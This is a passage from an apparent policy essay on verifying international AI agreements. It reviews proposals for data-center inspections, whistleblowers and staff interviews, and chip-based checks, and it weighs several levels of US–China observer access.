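Supporters of admitting observers point out that the alternatives are not ready. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centers, can often substitute for verification technology that does not yet exist. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, takes a similar view in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). He expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean shutting down data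 centers and relying on inspectors and satellites.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about relying on people for evidence. They identify six ways to check compliance, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little preparation, but interviews work only if people with something to hide cannot lie convincingly. The other three rely on AI chips or devices attached to them, and most need years of engineering. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can expose secrets and concentrate power, so they want it limited to large-scale computing, with models, data and code kept confidential throughout.

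*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would leave trial inspections of data centers until the fifth phase of a long plan for an international AI agency. It notes that the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. The MIRI draft is far more ambitious. It would give the United States and China each an independent verification effort, and would require a treaty and probably statutes in both countries.

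Much of this work concerns data centers and companies, where the largest training runs happen. An observer at an AI safety institute would see little of that, so she would be less useful at levels 1 and 2. Sheehan thinks a serious dialogue often makes clear whether the other side has put real thought and effort into a risk. Six months of shared testing should show this better than a few days of meetings, though it would reveal competence more reliably than honesty.

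That benefit is enough to justify levels 1 and 2, which need no new American regulation and expose few secrets. Level 3 has much greater drawbacks, and its main benefit is checking whether research breaks an agreed limit. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit on AI research or training, so an observer reading training code today would have no rule to check it against.
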